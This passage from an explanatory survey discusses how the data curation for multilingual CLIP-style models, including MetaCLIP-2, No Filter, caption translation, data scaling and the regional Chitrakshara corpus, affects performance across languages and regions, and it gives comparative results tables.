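| The same, with a larger vocabulary | 64.7% | 32.7% | 47.4% |

Surprisingly, the separate thresholds mainly helped English, adding 3.6 points on ImageNet and almost nothing on the two multilingual tests. Chuang and colleagues explain that the English threshold had let common concepts dominate the data in the other languages. The worked example suggests another explanation. Lower thresholds remove mostly non-English pairs, raising the English share from 71% to 91% in the example, so the model sees more English when the total amount of training is fixed. The other languages kept their scores with fewer distinct pairs, which suggests that the discarded pairs were largely redundant.

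The last row changes the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model reads. Increasing the vocabulary from 250,000 to 900,000 pieces helped the other languages more than using separate thresholds did. Small vocabularies tend to break words in less common languages into many short fragments.

### What has surpassed it

MetaCLIP-2 no longer leads at matching pictures with captions in many languages. *Clipstral* (2026) introduces a model of the same name from the French company Mistral and compares it with 13 other open models of up to 4 billion parameters. Clipstral did best at multilingual retrieval, although it is smaller than both versions of MetaCLIP-2 in the comparison (1.2 billion parameters, against 1.9 and 3.6 billion). Clipstral's text encoder started from an existing Mistral model, and Clipstral differs from MetaCLIP-2 in many other ways, so the result does not show that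 Mistral selected its data better.

On CVQA, MetaCLIP-2's 57.4% was a record only for CLIP-style models. GPT-4o, which generates text, had already scored 74.3% in local languages in 2024.

### What the method inherits

Most of MetaCLIP-2's concept lists come from Wikipedia, so they share the gaps and bad translations of its smaller editions. A concept that appears in neither Wikipedia nor a WordNet can't be matched, and a picture of it is always dropped unless its caption matches another concept. Suppose jallikattu were missing from the Tamil list. A caption that mentions "jallikattu festival" would still match "festival", but if "festival" were so common that only 4% of its pairs were kept, the photograph would have a 4% chance of being kept. If jallikattu were on the list as a rare concept, the photograph would certainly be kept.

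Mistakes in identifying a caption's language have a similar effect, because the program then searches the wrong list. The language of web captions is hard to identify. Nguyen and colleagues note that many captions are short, ungrammatical phrases strung together, sometimes in more than one language. Wang and colleagues used the web page's language tag to avoid such errors. They left Cusco Quechua out of their language experiments because their detection software did not support it. The languages that lack good detection software are mostly those with little text, so identification errors probably affect those languages most.

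The imbalance between languages is the largest problem. The collection by Wang and colleagues has almost 1,000 English pairs for every Telugu pair and about 35,000 for every Maori pair. A method that preserves such ratios will still produce a model that is much better in English. In tests by Han and colleagues, for example, MetaCLIP-2 scored much higher in English than in Swahili.

Manea and colleagues found that models choosing between English captions and captions in another language systematically preferred the English ones, even when the correct caption was in the other language. This happened even in languages that the models otherwise handled well. The preference was generally weaker in CLIP-style models than in those that generate text. A photo search covering pages in many languages could therefore favour English pages over better matches.

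### Dropping the English filter

*No Filter* tested the effect of the English filter on its own by training three versions of a SigLIP model, each on 10 billion pairs. The first used only English pairs, the second used pairs in all languages, and the third used the same pairs as the second, with the text machine-translated into English. The paper repeated each run three times to see how much the results varied by chance.

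Adding worldwide pictures mostly improved recognition of objects in poorer homes. On Dollar Street, the English-only model recognised 62.4% of objects in the richest homes and 29.9% in the poorest, a gap of 32.5 points. Training on translated worldwide pairs narrowed the gap to 27.4 points. The worldwide model's image features also contained more information about places. Given 25 examples from each country, a simple classifier correctly identified the country of a GeoDE photograph 37% of the time with these features and 23% of the time with the English-only model's.

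The researchers also had the models identify MaRVL's concepts in its photographs. Training on the translated worldwide pairs raised accuracy from 68.3% to 70.0%, with gains for Indonesian, Turkish and Chinese. Accuracy for Tamil and Swahili stayed about the same. Removing a filter can only restore pictures that are on the web, and far fewer of those have Tamil or Swahili captions.

### Translating the captions

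Translating captions into English makes it possible to use images from non-English pairs without having to handle non-English text. Nguyen and colleagues took 128 million pairs from a web crawl and translated every caption into English with NLLB, a model that covers 200 languages. They then rescored all the pairs with a filtering model and trained a CLIP model on the best ones. Before translation, English pairs made up about a third of the crawl but dominated the top-scoring pairs. After translation, most of the top-scoring pairs were originally in other languages.

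| Training data | Pairs | ImageNet | GeoDE (worst region) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best English pairs only | 16.0 million | 28.3% | 66.6% |
| Best pairs with original captions | 25.6 million | 31.6% | 68.8% |
| The same pictures, captions translated | 25.6 million | 30.4% | 66.8% |
| Best pairs chosen after translation | 25.6 million | 32.9% | 70.9% |
| Second and fourth rows combined | 51.2 million | 33.6% | 72.5% |

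The third row shows that translation alone hurt performance, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to noise in the translations. The improvement came from selecting the data again after translation, which replaced about a third of the images. With ten times as much training, the combined set's lead over pairs with original captions grew from 2.0 to 4.2 points on ImageNet.

A model trained this way works only in English, so someone would have to retrain its text encoder before anyone could use it in Tamil. Translating English captions into Tamil is the usual shortcut, but Ye and colleagues recommend training on captions by native speakers where possible.

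### Collecting more pairs

Wang and colleagues tested whether more data alone would solve the problem. They drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs from their set of 100 billion and trained models on each of the three sets. Every model was trained on 100 billion pairs in total, with the smaller sets repeated to reach that number, so the models differ in the variety of their data but not in the amount of training. The table shows accuracy for the largest model.

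| Distinct pairs | ImageNet | XM3600, high-resource languages | XM3600, seven low-resource languages | Naming the country (Dollar Street) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 70.4% | 46.6% | 13.4% | 35.4% |
| 10 billion | 74.4% | 56.9% | 26.3% | 40.9% |
| 100 billion | 75.1% | 58.2% | 29.1% | 46.3% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that the last tenfold increase in data helped low-resource languages more than high-resource ones. But it added only 2.8 points for low-resource languages, compared with 12.9 points from the previous increase. Maori stayed at about 1% throughout. Even the full collection has only about a million Maori pairs, and some of those may be mislabelled or poorly translated. The gap between the richest and poorest homes on Dollar Street also stayed at about 32 points.

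Changing the proportions is a more direct remedy. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues raised each of the seven low-resource languages to 1% of the training data. Results improved for those languages and fell slightly for the others, but the average across all languages rose. For Maori, this is a thousandfold increase. Training on 100 billion pairs would repeat each Maori pair about 1,000 times, so the model might memorise the pairs instead of learning the language.

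Repetition could be combined with MetaCLIP-2's thresholds. In the worked example, showing each of the smaller language's 14 pairs four times would give it 56, almost as many as it got with the English threshold, and the most common concept would still make up 29% of them. The experiments described here don't test this combination.

### Building a regional corpus

Developers who collect data for one region can adapt their filters to its languages. For *Chitrakshara*, Khan, Faraz and colleagues (2026) searched 95 snapshots of the web from 2013 to 2023 for pages in 11 Indian languages. They produced one set of 50 million pages with 193 million images and a separate set of 44 million image-caption pairs. SEA-VL's crawled collection is also regional but far smaller.

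Khan and colleagues compared their dataset, *Chitrakshara*, with mOSCAR, a collection in 163 languages. *Chitrakshara* has 6.7 million Tamil pages, about 185 times as many as mOSCAR's 36,000. mOSCAR used only three snapshots, but *Chitrakshara* used only about 32 times as many, and snapshots overlap, so filtering probably accounts for much of the difference. One common filter discards text to which a language model assigns low probability. If the model was trained mainly on English, the filter will discard a lot of good Tamil.

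A regional corpus can have the same imbalances on a smaller scale. In one corpus of Indian-language web pages, 48% of the caption pairs are in Hindi, and only 0.3% each are in Punjabi and Assamese. Another 26% are in English, because Indian-language pages often have English alt text. Sorting pairs by caption language can therefore count very local pictures as English. News sites supply 76% of the pages, so politicians and public events are probably better represented than domestic settings such as kitchens.

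Khan and colleagues have not yet trained a model on *Chitrakshara*, so there is no direct evidence that it helps. It has about 870,000 Telugu caption pairs, compared with roughly 36 million in Wang and colleagues' private collection, but anyone can download *Chitrakshara*.

### When diversity costs accuracy in English

Some of these changes lowered ImageNet accuracy and others raised it. The table shows the difference in percentage points within each study. The studies used different models, so the rows are not directly comparable.

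| Change to the training data | ImageNet | Wider test |
|---|---|---|
| *No Filter*: English to worldwide pairs, same amount of training | −3.5 | +2.3 (landmarks) |
| *No Filter*: the same, with translated text | −2.1 | +5.6 (landmarks) |
| MetaCLIP-2, larger model: English to worldwide, same amount of training | −0.9 | +13.0 (landmarks) |
| MetaCLIP-2, larger model: English to worldwide, 2.3 times the training | +0.9 | +16.2 (landmarks) |
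| Nguyen and colleagues: pairs chosen after translation instead of before | +1.3 | +2.1 (GeoDE, worst region) |
| Wang and colleagues: 10 billion to 100 billion distinct pairs | +0.7 | +1.3 (landmarks) |

The losses occur where worldwide pairs replace English ones in a fixed amount of training. ImageNet's pictures are mostly Western and its labels are English, so Japanese or Turkish pairs are less useful for that test. Nguyen and colleagues also kept the number of pairs fixed but did not see these losses, because they had only 128 million pairs to choose from and good English ones were scarce. Translation let them replace weak English pairs with better foreign ones. *No Filter* had a far larger supply.

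Developers can limit the loss without increasing the total amount of training. *No Filter* tested two methods. The first trains a model on worldwide data and finishes with a short period of English-only training. The second mixes five parts English data with one part worldwide data from the start. Both kept ImageNet accuracy at about 70.3%, the same as the English-only model, and raised landmark accuracy from 43.8% to about 46%. That increase is less than half of the gain from using worldwide pairs throughout.

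A team that needs a small model, perhaps to run on a phone, may have to accept some loss of accuracy in English. MetaCLIP-2's smaller version lost 0.7 points on ImageNet even with the extra training. That is a small loss for a product aimed at Swahili or Tamil speakers, and the same model scored 55.1% on CVQA in local languages, more than 5 points above the large version of mSigLIP.
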